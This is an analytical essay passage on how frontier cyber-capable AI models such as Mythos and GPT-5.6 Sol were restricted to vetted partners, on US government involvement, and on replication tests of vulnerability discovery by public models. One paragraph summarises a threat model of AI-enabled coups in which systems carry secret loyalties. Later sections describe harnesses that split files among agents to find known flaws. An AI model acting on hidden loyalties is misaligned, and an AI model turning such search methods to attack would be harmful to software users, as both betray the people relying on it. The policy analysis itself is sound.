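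It then considers a bank and an attacker who have the same model. The bank should have the advantage, because it can scan its own source code and fix what it finds, while the attacker has to work from outside. In the 100-flaw example, suppose that not having the source code halves the number of flaws attackers find, whichever model they use. A vendor left out under restriction would then have 15 × 0.75 = 11.25 exposed flaws while the restriction holds, compared with 40 × 0.40 = 16 under open access. Both figures are half their earlier values, so restriction still does better. The bank's advantage favours open access only if not having the source code hinders attackers more when they have the stronger model, and R Street offers no evidence of that. Many banks also run vendor software whose source code they may not have.

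Restricting access also excludes people with specialist knowledge. In their April 2026 essay *Mythos and Cybersecurity*, the security technologist Bruce Schneier and David Lie argue that fifty companies cannot replace the expertise of the whole research community. They write that language models do best on code that resembles their training data, such as browsers and the Linux kernel, and are likely to do worse on industrial control systems, medical devices, regional banking software and old embedded systems. An attacker who knows one of these fields could supply the knowledge the model lacks.

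While the restriction holds, this expert attacker doesn't have the model either. The danger from such an attacker begins when the head start ends, and the best preparation is to get specialists in those fields working with the model before then. Schneier and Lie want roughly this, with structured access for academics, control-systems engineers and medical-device security specialists, and say that transparency need not mean making such models widely available. The tiers Anthropic introduced in October partly meet this need, since specialists can now apply for themselves. Someone still has to reach specialists who haven't heard of the programme, such as engineers who maintain old water-pump controllers.

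### Claims that outsiders cannot check

Anthropic reported that its security contractors agreed with Mythos Preview's severity ratings in 89% of 198 cases. Schneier and Lie point out that this figure omits how often the model flagged sound code. Users need to know the model's precision, the share of reported flaws that are real, because each false report takes up a skilled person's time. A company that chooses which results to publish can show many real discoveries without revealing how much work it took to separate them from the false reports.

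By June, Schneier (2026) was blunter, complaining in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* that almost none of the flaws the programme had found had patches, that something about the data looked "fishy", and that Anthropic was asking people to trust it instead of releasing details. He also stated flatly that Mythos was no better than other models at finding flaws, which he could not have known without the details he was asking for. The secrecy prevented critics from supporting their claims and the public from checking Anthropic's.

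Open access would solve part of this problem. Anyone could run the model on code with known flaws and count its false alarms. With downloadable weights, they could also be sure that two laboratories had tested the same model, whereas a company can change a model it hosts. *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution* (Konwinski, 2026) reports that Anthropic adopted a policy in 2026 that could silently worsen answers for users who seemed to be training a competing model, and reversed it after researchers objected.

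But neither kind of open access would reveal how many flaws Glasswing's partners found, how many they fixed, or how long it took, because only the partners and Anthropic have those figures. Outsiders can also check a model without it being released to everyone, as the UK AI Security Institute did when it tested Mythos. Schneier and Lie therefore call for independent audits, compulsory publication of overall performance figures, and funded access for academic and civil-society researchers. A developer could do all of this while keeping the model restricted.

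### Power over who gets access

Andy Konwinski, a co-founder of the software company Databricks, makes an economic and scientific case against concentrating AI in a few companies. He compares AI to railways, electricity and the internet, which changed who could take part in the economy. He argues that if scientists can use the best models only by joining a few companies or getting their permission, those companies also decide which research anyone can do. He calls this a "permissioned frontier". He takes the risks of misuse seriously, but thinks safety depends on many people being able to find and correct mistakes. Schneier and Lie raise a related concern about legitimacy, that Anthropic was deciding which parts of the world's infrastructure to defend first and the people who would suffer from a bad choice had no say in it.

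*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025), published by the research organisation Forethought, describes how advanced AI could make it easier to seize power. Seizing power has usually required the cooperation of many soldiers and officials, who could refuse. AI could weaken this check in three ways. Leaders could replace staff with AI systems loyal only to them. Developers could build secret loyalties into systems that an army or a government then adopts. And a few people could get exclusive access to superhuman abilities in weapons development, strategy, persuasion and cyberattack.

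Restricted access mainly affects the last of these, and it can reduce or increase the danger depending on what the developer would have done otherwise. Giving a model to 200 organisations spreads power more widely than keeping it for the developer's own staff, but less widely than releasing it. Davidson and colleagues recommend sharing the most advanced systems with multiple stakeholders, which is well short of sharing them with everyone. The recipients' independence matters more here than their number. Two hundred companies that all depend on the same developer's goodwill are a weaker check than a legislature, a court and a few rival firms with access of their own.

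Downloadable weights limit this power more than a public service does, because no company or government can switch them off. R Street Institute's *Model Panic* argues that developers in Jakarta or Nairobi won't rely on technology that Washington can disable, and that Beijing may restrict its best models too. But weights do not spread power evenly, because a company with a large data centre can run vastly more copies of a model than a university can. The developer's staff also have each new model before anyone else, even if the company later publishes it. Konwinski explicitly rejects "openness at all costs". His remedy is a research commons with public and philanthropic money, its own computing power and access to the best models.

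Companies on both sides stand to gain from the policy they favour. Firms that sell chips and hosting tend to support open weights, while the leading developers, whose margins would shrink if AI became a commodity, are more sceptical (Axios, *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI*, 2026). Artzi complains in *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions* (2026) that these commercial interests have kept the debate shallow.

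### Uses that nobody planned

A committee choosing who gets access to a model would probably not think of a radio station in the far north of New Zealand. Yet a broadcaster there has been building speech models for te reo Māori, a language with almost no commercial market, under a licence that keeps the recordings with the communities that gave them. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) also describes an app that lets East African farmers diagnose diseased cassava plants without a phone signal, and a national model that a Swiss consortium trained and published in full. Raffi Krikorian, Mozilla's chief technology officer, writes that "None of them asked permission." Konwinski makes the same point about the early internet, where open protocols let people build whole industries that no single company could have planned.

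These examples show the value of being able to adapt a model and run it anywhere. They are weak evidence about Mythos, because none of them needed the strongest model in the world. The cassava model, for example, fits on a phone. In a July statement for Anthropic, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, agreed that open-weight models without dangerous abilities are a public good. The dispute is over whether unplanned uses of the most capable models are valuable enough to justify the risk.

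Nobody can count the uses that people would have found for a model if they had had access to it. But a restriction of a few months mostly delays such uses, and for most work outside security the delay ended with Fable 5 in June. The loss is greater if restrictions become permanent, or if developers extend them to fields such as biology, where unexpected discoveries could matter most.

### If the model also helps attackers

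Fort's argument depends on attackers already having most of what the model offers. If the restricted model gives them something important and new, his case against restriction fails, however good AISLE's harness is. Nvidia's letter has a similar weakness. It says defenders need models comparable to those of attackers who use advanced AI. That is a strong argument once such attackers have an equal model, but releasing one before then would help attackers as well as defenders.

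The argument about excluded defenders holds up better, because a hospital's need for help does not shrink when attackers become more dangerous. It then supports vetting more people faster, or giving them finished security work without the model. The demands for outside checks and for limits on private power also remain, and become more pressing as the model becomes more dangerous. They support audits and a varied group of independent recipients. The argument from unplanned uses still holds in fields where the model cannot do much damage, and a public service that filters requests in other fields can allow many of these uses.

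If a model greatly helps attackers, the case for publishing its weights is much weaker than the case against letting one company choose who uses it.

### Developers cannot recall released weights

Supporters of restriction have a strong argument against downloadable weights, which is that a mistaken release can't be undone. Amodei makes this argument, and Nvidia concedes in its letter that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. Built-in safeguards don't solve the problem. *AI Researchers and Executives Continue to Underestimate the Near-Future Risks* points out that users can remove them with further training. Tests before release can't permanently establish that a model is safe either, because people may later build a better harness that gets more out of it.

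A simple calculation shows what permanence costs. Let *h* be the chance that a model proves harmful on balance. If it is safe, releasing it brings a benefit *G* each month, and if it is harmful, a loss *L* each month. Waiting *w* months would reveal which it is. After *T* months an equal open-weight model appears anyway, and the release no longer makes a difference. Publishing the weights now is better than waiting only if

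*h* / (1 − *h*) < (*G* × *w*) / (*L* × *T*).

A developer that opens a public service can close it after *w* months if it proves harmful, so the condition is only *h* / (1 − *h*) < *G* / *L*. If the benefit and loss are equal, the wait is six months and an equal model would appear in two years, the developer should publish weights only if the chance of harm is below 20%, but it could open a service if the chance is below 50%. If the possible loss were a hundred times the benefit, these limits would fall to about 0.25% for weights and 1% for a service.

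The gap between the two limits depends on *T*. If an equally capable open model will appear in six months anyway, the two limits are the same, and permanence adds nothing to the case for waiting. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) cites a July estimate from the UK AI Security Institute that the leading open-weight models trail the best closed ones by four to seven months in cyber abilities. If that estimate holds, refusing to publish weights gives defenders only months of extra time. Who publishes first still matters, because each developer that releases weights shortens *T* for the others.

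Amodei worries most about biological misuse, which he thinks could cause far greater losses than other kinds. He fears that a capable model could help people quickly make pandemic viruses from widely available materials, while a defence would take years to organise. The Wilson Center's *The Paramount Importance of Open Models for American AI* accepts that released weights cannot be recalled but argues that attackers would still lack the expertise, laboratories and materials. This argument is much weaker for cyberattacks, which need no laboratory.

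Amodei wants compulsory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, but not a ban on open-weight models. He says the tests should establish whether broad access helps defenders more than attackers. The harder disagreement is about what to do when the tests are inconclusive. AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* would permit powerful open models by default and restrict them only if there is evidence of an unacceptable risk that less burdensome measures cannot reduce. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) would make openness depend on demonstrated safety, with more capable models released in stages. Lambert (2026) still listed whether open technology platforms are controllable among the field's questions in *Open Language Models*, an October lecture at Harvard.

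## Governments choosing who gets access

Konwinski aimed his complaint about a "permissioned frontier" at AI companies. From June 2026, the US government also helped decide who could use new models before the public. An organisation with early access under the government's arrangements is a trusted partner. To see what officials add, we have to compare the partners they approved with those that Anthropic or OpenAI would have picked alone. Showing that some restriction beats open access isn't enough, because the companies were already restricting access.

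### The June executive order

On 2 June, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. Under the order, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence service, uses a classified test of models' cyber abilities to decide which are "covered frontier models". The developer of such a model can volunteer to give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", and to work with officials to choose those partners. The order sets no limit on how long the partners can then have the model before the public does.

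A draft from May would have allowed a review of up to 90 days, and some in the industry wanted 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), a lobbying firm's analysis. The length matters because rival developers keep working during a review. If an open-weight model catches up four to seven months after a closed one is ready, a 30-day review uses up a seventh to a quarter of that time before any outside defender has the model. A 90-day review would have used up at least two fifths. Government agencies can use the month to secure their own systems, but a browser maker or a power company doesn't benefit until later.

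In the order, Trump also told CISA, the civilian cybersecurity agency, to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including covered frontier models "where appropriate". Critics of Project Glasswing said a company would overlook these organisations.

Trump's executive order states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises mandatory licensing or preclearance. The law firm WilmerHale concludes in a client note, *New Executive Order Addressing Early Government Access to Frontier AI Models*, that the government has no veto and that developers keep control of release dates. Another law firm, Ropes & Gray, warns in *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) that companies could come to feel obliged to follow the voluntary arrangements. The disclaimer also covers only that one section of the order, so officials remained free to use whatever powers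 they had under other laws.

### Export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

They used one of those powers within two weeks. Days after Anthropic unveiled Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using either, citing national security. Anthropic disputed the directive but took both models offline, as Roytburg and Nolan (2026) report in *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model*. It may have cut off all users because a public service doesn't normally check its customers' citizenship. The biologist and the accountant lost the Mythos-class model they had just gained.

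On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers, while Fable 5 stayed offline, according to AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026). Restoring the less filtered model first fits the logic of differential access, since officials could know who its users were. The two weeks before that are harder to defend on the same logic, because no outside defender could use the new models to find and fix flaws.

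Alex Stamos, a security expert at Stanford and former security chief of Facebook, told reporters that "pretty much nobody in the cybersecurity industry" believed the action against Fable had a factual basis. He works for an AI security company and did not have the government's classified information. The government published no evidence to rebut his claim. On 30 June, Anthropic said the administration had lifted the controls on both models.

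### GPT-5.6 Sol and its approved customers

OpenAI showed the government its new model, GPT-5.6 Sol, before launch. On 26 June it announced that, at the government's request, it would at first give access only to a small group of trusted partners. There were roughly 20, none of whom OpenAI named. Roytburg and Nolan report that OpenAI described the selection as a process in which the company shared names and the government gave feedback. OpenAI expected to expand the list the following week and to release the model generally within weeks.

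OpenAI went along but said it did not want "this kind of government access process" to become "the long-term default". It said Sol did not cross its threshold for critical cyber risk, since in tests on Firefox and Chrome the model found the beginnings of an exploit but did not produce a working one. But it acknowledged that people might get more out of Sol by combining it with other tools, and gave that uncertainty as a reason for a phased release. Some of the delay might therefore have happened without the government.

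Lori Trahan, a Democratic member of Congress who had co-written a bipartisan AI bill, objected to "appointees in Washington deciding who's in and who's out". Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, said the country had been under an "informal" licensing regime "with no consistent rules" since Mythos. Jonathan Iwry of the Wharton Accountable AI Lab called it "a backdoor licensing regime" built from existing legal powers. Iwry's description fits the Commerce directive best. OpenAI could in principle have refused the request about Sol, but it had just seen the government take a competitor's best models off the market, which made the request harder to refuse.

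### Gold Eagle

Trump had also given the Treasury 30 days to form a clearinghouse, a central body that collects reports of software flaws, confirms them and coordinates the fixes. The White House launched it as Gold Eagle on 14 July. In its announcement, the White House (2026) said Gold Eagle had already begun to take in and prioritise flaws from across industries, but did not say how many had been received or fixed, or which companies were involved.

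Gold Eagle can coordinate repairs but cannot order them. At the launch, officials had not said which agency would run it day to day or how it would protect sensitive data (SC Media, *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination*, 2026). In August CISA added a reporting tool that spots duplicate reports and helps confirm real ones (Jamison, *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting*, 2026). This could help with the duplicates that Linux maintainers had complained about. The experts Geller interviewed for *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (2026) thought the government had overpromised, but that Gold Eagle could help organisations decide what to patch first.

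A cybersecurity lawyer warned in Pape's *The catch in Trump's new bank cybersecurity hub* (2026) that reporting flaws to Gold Eagle could expose a bank to regulators or lawsuits, which gives banks a reason not to report them. The Treasury leads the clearinghouse, and one of its bureaus, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, supervises national banks. Reporting a flaw to Anthropic or to the bank's software vendor does not raise this concern.

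A store of unfixed flaws is also a target for attackers. Bracken (2026), in *Financial regulators defend cyber practices as AI attacks escalate*, reports that an intruder got into part of the systems of FinCEN, the Treasury's financial crime unit, in late November, and that the CIA and FBI had also recently suffered breaches. Bracken doesn't connect any of these breaches with Gold Eagle, but they show that giving information to the government carries a risk, just as adding each extra company to a partner list does.

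On 17 July, CNBC's *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) reported that the government would have to approve the partner lists for Project Glasswing and OpenAI's Daybreak, and that Gold Eagle would let the White House decide which companies could use new models. A White House official denied this, saying that "decisions on timing and scope of releases rest entirely with the companies". CNBC attributed each claim about future approval to one unnamed person. The order also gives the clearinghouse no role in choosing partners, a task that belongs to the separate, voluntary framework. But the denial is hard to reconcile with events in June, when the government determined both the timing and the scope of two releases.

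### A framework that only some companies have seen

That voluntary framework was due on 1 August. The White House said it had met the deadline but would not say what the framework contained (Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026)). On 4 August officials went through it with selected companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft (Forlini's *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026)). Nvidia staff also took part.

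The public knows the terms mostly from people who described those meetings to reporters. They told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that a covered model is a closed one with state-of-the-art capabilities that poses national security risks, and that the framework doesn't clearly define "state of the art" or "national security risk". During the 30-day review, the model stays in a high-security environment, fewer employees may use it, and logs record who uses it. Officials encouraged companies to submit models close to their final form, which makes the tests more relevant to what users will get but leaves less room to run the review alongside the developer's own preparations.

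Secrecy puts smaller developers at a disadvantage. More than 25 groups from the left and right, led by Americans for Responsible Innovation and the Center for Democracy and Technology, asked the White House in September to publish the framework. The administration had generally left smaller and open-source companies out of its briefings, according to *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026). Many of these companies will never build a covered model, so they won't face a review. Companies close to the threshold are disadvantaged because they have to guess where it lies, while their largest competitors have been told.

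The public lost another source of information in June. Administration officials told the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's testing unit, to pause its public reports on AI models while agencies carried out the order, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*.

Organisations that wanted to become trusted partners were no better informed. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House’s AI Whitelist* reported confusion about the programme in September, and suggested that membership might be among "the hottest tickets in corporate America". On 9 October there were still no public criteria, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026).

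### The exemption for open models

The people who spoke to Axios said the framework leaves out open models and doesn't restrict them after their release. This is partly realism, since the US government can't recall weights that people have already downloaded or make a Chinese developer join a voluntary review in Washington.

The exemption is much harder to justify for American open-weight models that haven't been released yet. Because a developer can't withdraw published weights, a review before release matters more for an open model than for a closed one of equal ability. Yet the reported framework exempts open models and applies the review only to closed ones. It also lets a developer avoid the review by publishing the weights.

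David Sacks, an investor and former White House AI adviser, made a different objection in July, when Moonshot AI's open-weight Kimi K3 beat the best American models on at least one independent benchmark. "This is how you lose the AI race," he wrote, because the rest of the world would not follow American rules. A few weeks' delay to Sol can't explain how Moonshot built a model that good. But Sacks's point holds for attackers, since limiting a model to a list of partners serves no purpose once attackers can download an equal one.

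In June Sacks partly blamed Amodei for the government's scrutiny, saying Amodei had told Washington that he had "created a cyber weapon called Mythos". Sacks conceded that there was "some truth" in the warning. The two complaints are compatible, but they imply different remedies. The government should do less if Amodei exaggerated, but if he was right and open models are catching up, it should use the remaining time to give more defenders access to the restricted model.

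### What officials may know about applicants

The best argument for government selection is that intelligence agencies know things that companies don't. Anthropic can check an applicant's website, tax records and security controls, but the NSA might know that the applicant is a front for a foreign intelligence service, the kind of attacker that company vetting is worst at stopping.

The 100-flaw example gives an idea of what such knowledge is worth. Suppose that 20 vendors have the restricted model and 180 don't. While the restriction holds, they have 20 × 12 + 180 × 22.5 = 4,290 exposed flaws between them. If attackers get the model, the total rises by 7,150, to 20 × 32 + 180 × 60 = 11,440. Taking one vendor off the list adds 10.5 exposed flaws, because that vendor now has to work with the public model. If it would have leaked the model with probability *q*, and nobody else would have, officials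 should strike it off when

*q* > 10.5 / 7,150 ≈ 0.0015,

or about one in 680. Even a vague warning could justify a refusal. The real threshold is higher for a hosted model, where a developer can close a misused account.

Officials could easily abuse this power. Because so little suspicion is enough to keep a company out, an official who wants to punish a critic or favour a donor can nearly always find some, and can keep the reason classified. A rejected company has little recourse, because the government has published no criteria to appeal to and Trump's order expressly creates no rights that anyone can enforce in court. There is no public evidence that officials have refused an applicant for political reasons, but there is also no public record of refusals to check.

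The NSA also has a conflict of interest. It defends American networks and spies on foreign ones, and unfixed flaws are useful for spying. During a review, it may have a powerful model that no outside defender can use. The order requires "appropriate" limits on how the government uses its access, but the framework that would define them is secret.

### Accountability and coordination

A second argument for letting governments choose is legitimacy, which Schneier and Lie found lacking in Anthropic's choices. Voters can remove a government and Congress can question its officials, but they can hold officials responsible only for choices they can see. The public currently knows more about Anthropic's choices than about the government's, because the company named its launch partners and published the conditions for its tiers.

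The Federation of American Scientists proposes two changes. NIST would publish criteria based on what an organisation does, so that a water utility, for example, could tell whether it qualified. Federally funded research centres such as MITRE would assess the tests for covered models, because at present the NSA both sets the threshold and decides which models meet it. These centres don't depend on AI developers for money, so they can credibly judge a developer's model. They are less independent of the government, because the centres the Federation picked already work under contract for the Defense Department, which includes the NSA. They would probably catch technical errors, but would be less likely to object if officials set the threshold to suit themselves.

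Governments can also coordinate across sectors, which a single developer can't. Anthropic doesn't know which hospitals OpenAI has approved, and many of the same large companies got early access to both developers' models. An official who saw both lists could direct the second model to an organization that had neither. This is a good reason to share the lists, though the order doesn't instruct anyone to.

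Most of Gold Eagle's work doesn't depend on choosing who gets a model. It can remove duplicates and rank flaws whether the person reporting them used Mythos, a public service or an open-weight model, and it would probably be more useful with more contributors. So even if Gold Eagle succeeds, that won't show that the government was right to approve the partner list.

### Foreign governments and firms

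Only a government can impose export controls or negotiate with other governments over access, so control over foreign use is the most distinctive benefit of government selection. That control is also what puts friendly countries at a disadvantage.

In September the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to the UK's AI Security Institute until the US government had tested them. A senior official told Politico that this was "because they're American companies", and that the aim was to secure US systems before sharing the models with partners. Anthropic had already withheld Claude Mythos 5.1 from the institute and offered it only to a set of US organisations, though it said it was working with the government to give international partners access as quickly as possible. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reports both decisions.

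Since the UK founded the institute in 2023, leading developers have voluntarily let it test models before release. This worked while the developers decided for themselves, but when the US government asked them to wait, the institute had no legal right to insist on access.

The EU has relied more on law. WilmerHale describes its rules, like China's, as much more prescriptive than Trump's order. But EU regulators have little power over a model that its developer has not yet offered in the European market. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, got privileged access in June when Anthropic chose it as a Glasswing member. After the August meetings, it was unclear whether any foreign government could be a trusted partner. The EU declined to comment and the UK did not respond, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026).

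| Government | How it sought access | What limited it |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Voluntary review before partners, export controls, a say in who the partners are | Developers can decline the review, at least on paper |
| United Kingdom | Voluntary testing by its AI Security Institute | Developers' goodwill and, from September, US requests |
| European Union | Binding rules, and ENISA's place in Project Glasswing | Anthropic's choice of members and unclear US policy on foreign partners |

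Putting American organisations first makes some sense, because each extra country adds people who might leak the model and a government has a duty to its own citizens. But Americans also use foreign companies' products, such as Samsung phones and computers with SK Hynix memory. Both companies joined Glasswing in June. If a US-only rule keeps them from the newest model, the flaws they fail to find will expose American users too. Such a rule would also strengthen R Street's argument that foreign developers won't rely on technology Washington can disable.

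### The arrangements in December

By then, the government's role had become part of the ordinary terms of service. Anthropic requires joint review with the US government for its Specialized tier but not for the other two, which also include Mythos models. Government approval therefore seems to have become a condition only for the least filtered access, although CNBC's source had predicted in July that every partner would need it.

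This could change after Democrats take control of the House in January. Maxine Waters, the senior Democrat on the House Financial Services Committee, told regulators at a hearing on 1 December that "things will change here" then. She was talking about cyber threats and financial regulation, not trusted partners, but a House committee can demand documents, and the framework and the list of approved companies are obvious ones to request.

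### Did the government change who got access or what they fixed?

In each case, the government clearly changed who had access, compared with what the company had done or would probably have done alone.

| Decision | The company's own course | With the government involved |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June | Fable 5 public, Mythos 5 for Glasswing members | Both offline; Mythos 5 back for a small group after two weeks; controls on both lifted on 30 June |
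| GPT-5.6 Sol, June | A phased release, probably wider at the start | Roughly 20 approved customers first |
| Mythos 5.1, September | Unknown, but Glasswing already had foreign members | A set of US organisations; the UK institute left out |
| Specialized tier, October | Anthropic's own vetting | Joint vetting, with no figures on refusals |

The first three decisions made access narrower or later. There is no public evidence that officials added any organisation that a company had left out, although Trump's order says rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities should get help. Such an addition would be the easiest benefit to demonstrate. In the 100-flaw example, replacing one vendor on the list with another leaves the total number of exposed flaws unchanged, so the swap helps only if the new vendor's software matters more. Officials could claim credit for such a swap if they had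 replaced a company that has a large security team with a neglected water utility.

The narrowing may have had benefits that outsiders cannot see. Perhaps officials recognised a front company among OpenAI's proposed customers, or found something during a review that led a developer to strengthen its filters. Neither the government nor the companies have reported such a case or said how many names the government struck out in June.

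Even less is known about fixes. OpenAI did not publish what Sol's first customers repaired in the weeks before general release, and Gold Eagle's launch announcement contains no figures to compare its later work with. An increase in patches during the summer would not show that Trump's order led to more fixes, because Glasswing members were already repairing flaws with Mythos Preview before he signed it.

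On the public record, government selection has caused measurable delays and loss of access, while its benefits remain possible but undemonstrated. Officials could provide better evidence without revealing secrets by publishing how many organisations the companies proposed, how many the government refused or added, and which sectors and countries these came from. If officials had approved nearly every proposed name unchanged, the main effect of their involvement would have been delay.

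## Can openly available models match the restricted one?

Anthropic, and later US officials, restricted Mythos-class models in the belief that attackers could not get the same abilities elsewhere. If they were wrong, it hardly matters who chose the partners. People without access to Mythos Preview could not test this belief directly, but they could test whether other models reproduced its results. Anthropic described some of the flaws the model had found once vendors had patched them, and the code from before the patches is public. In a replication test, a tester gives that old code to another model and counts how often it finds the same flaw.

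Two flaws appear in most of these tests. One had been in FreeBSD, an operating system common on servers, for 17 years and could give an attacker complete control of some machines. The other had been in OpenBSD, a related system known for its security, for 27 years. The FreeBSD flaw is fairly easy to recognise once someone looks at the right code, but the OpenBSD flaw is much subtler.

### How much of the search comes ready-made

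Anthropic's harness ranked the files in a project by how promising they looked, sent many copies of Mythos Preview to search them, and used a second pass to filter out weak findings. In a replication test, the tester already knows where the flaw is and must decide how much to reveal to the model.

Fort gave the models the most information. He cut out the single function that contained each flaw, explained where its input came from, and asked eight small or cheap models about it once each. All eight found the FreeBSD flaw, including one that uses only 3.6 billion parameters at a time. For OpenBSD, the prompt also hinted at the kind of arithmetic error involved. One open-weight model, GPT-OSS-120b, explained that flaw in full, and another, Kimi K2, came close. Fort graded the other six from B+ to F, with the F going to a model that described the code as robust. He acknowledges that these scores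 are an upper bound on what the models would achieve if they had to search a whole project without hints.

*Needles and haystacks* (2026), published by Semgrep ten days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, tested five models on both flaws with varying amounts of help. Semgrep, which sells code-scanning tools, tested Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek R1 and Qwen 3.6 Plus. It first gave the models the whole file and ran each one eight times on each flaw. In only three of those 80 runs did a model name the right flaw as its main finding and explain part of it. GPT-5.4 did so twice for FreeBSD and Qwen once for OpenBSD. Opus 4.6 got to the right FreeBSD function in seven of eight runs, but only after reporting something else.

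When the researchers supplied only the function, Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini identified the FreeBSD flaw in all 24 of their runs, though Gemini did not explain how it worked. The OpenBSD flaw was still hard. Only three of 40 runs gave all three parts of a full explanation and concluded that the code was unsafe. Most of the others gave two parts.

Semgrep concludes that no model found either flaw without "extremely revealing hints". That conclusion is harsher than its run-by-run results, and it depends on counting the choice of function as a hint. A person who picks out one function in an operating system for the model does reveal a lot, but software can also make that selection.

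Vidoc Security's *We Reproduced Anthropic's Mythos Findings With Public Models* describes a harness that does this. Vidoc, which also sells code-security tools, used a free coding agent called opencode with GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6. The model under test divided the file into chunks, and a separate agent examined each one. The FreeBSD file had 42 chunks, and the flaw was in the thirtieth. Both models found it in all three runs, as they did a flaw in Botan, a cryptography library. Opus 4.6 also found the OpenBSD flaw in all three runs, but GPT-5.4 never did. At best, the models only partly identified flaws in the video software FFmpeg and the encryption library wolfSSL.

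Opus 4.6 failed in Semgrep's test when given a whole file. Vidoc's agents started from the same kind of input, and a simple division of labour was enough to change the result. Anyone can download that harness, including attackers, but a person still chose the file. Vidoc says scanning a file costs under $30, so searching 10,000 files could cost up to $300,000, excluding the cost of checking the findings. A government or a large vendor could afford this, and ranking the files first would make it cheaper.

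*Benchmarking Mythos-Linked Bug Rediscovery* (David and Gervais, 2026) is the most carefully controlled of these tests. The two University College London researchers gave three models the file containing each of six flaws, with tools for reading code but no internet access and no wording from the patches. Each model tried each flaw three times, and six of the 54 attempts succeeded. GPT-5.5 found the FreeBSD flaw every time and one of three FFmpeg flaws twice, Anthropic's model found the FreeBSD flaw once, and Kimi K2 found nothing. Most failures occurred because the model settled early on another plausible weakness in the file.

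This test's comparison between models needs some caution. David and Gervais call Anthropic's model Opus 4.7, but the identifier they list belongs to a version of Opus 4 from May 2025. Their budget was also small, at about $152 for all 54 attempts, with a limit of 15 minutes per stage. They do not claim to have reproduced Anthropic's search, which was much larger.

The developer who writes the blog *I've done some things* suspected that Anthropic was holding Mythos Preview back because it cost so much to run. To test other models, the developer built a benchmark called *Will It Mythos?* from nine flaws that Mythos Preview had found, gave each model the file containing the flaw, and let it read the rest of the project. Among models that attempted all nine, the best score was four, shared by GPT-5.5, Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.5 Flash, MiMo v2.5 Pro and the open-weight DeepSeek v4. Readers discussing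 the scores online said that GPT-5.5 Pro had found two of four when its budget ran out. The developer concluded that the flaws were harder to find than expected, which is more persuasive from someone who began as a sceptic.

| Test | What the models received | FreeBSD flaw | OpenBSD flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fort | The function, with context and hints | 8 of 8 models | 1 of 8 models in full |
| Semgrep, April | The function | 24 of 24 runs by Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini | 3 of 40 runs in full |
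| Vidoc Security | The file, which the model divided up | 6 of 6 runs | 3 of 6 runs, all by Opus 4.6 |
| David and Gervais | The file, with search tools | 4 of 9 runs | 0 of 9 runs |
| Semgrep, April | The file | 2 of 40 runs, in part | 1 of 40 runs, in part |

Public models could recognise the FreeBSD flaw in April. They might also have found it unaided, depending on the harness, but none of these tests required a model to choose which file to examine. Opus 4.6 found the OpenBSD flaw every time in one harness and never in another, so the OpenBSD results vary too much to support a general claim about public models.

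### False alarms on repaired code

Two days after Fort published his results, a reader pointed out that one of the models still reported a flaw in the repaired FreeBSD function. Fort then ran six models three times on each version. They flagged the flawed code in all 18 runs but also flagged the repaired code in 12 of 18. Only GPT-OSS-120b judged both versions correctly in every run.

If half the functions in a project were flawed, these models would have a precision of 18 out of 30, or 60%. Precision would be much lower on real code, where most functions are sound. If one function in a thousand is flawed, a model that flags every flawed function and 10% of the sound ones will produce about 100 false alarms for each real flaw. The eight-out-of-eight result is therefore weak evidence that a cheap model would be useful to a maintainer, who has to read the reports.

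Fort also tested more than 25 models on a short program that looks vulnerable but isn't, and some small models did better than much larger ones. But he first ran that test in May 2025, and Opus 4.6 has since passed it.

Vidoc doesn't say how many false alarms came from the other 41 chunks of the FreeBSD file. David and Gervais report that their models submitted 53 candidate flaws to get six successes, although some of the rest may be real flaws that nobody had recorded. Every file in their study contained a known flaw, so they could not measure how often the models would raise false alarms on clean code.

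A model that can build a working exploit is better placed to tell real flaws from false alarms, because the exploit proves that the flaw is real. *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a review of the public evidence by the independent research group Epoch AI, concludes that Mythos Preview's advantage in finding flaws probably lies mostly in fewer false alarms and better judgement of severity. Replication tests that count only correctly identified flaws don't measure either.

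### A benchmark that included Mythos

None of the replication tests ran Mythos Preview. In August 2026, Anthropic let business customers scan their code with Mythos 5 through Claude Security, so Semgrep could include a Mythos model in a benchmark. The benchmark covered one type of flaw, in which an application fails to check whether a user is allowed to see the record they request. Human reviewers had confirmed 144 such flaws in four codebases.

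Mythos found 20 of the 144 real flaws, a recall of 13.9%, with a precision of 80%. It ranked fifth of 17 configurations on precision and fifteenth on recall, according to Semgrep's *We benchmarked A LOT of models, here's how they compare to Mythos* (2026).

| Model | Access | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
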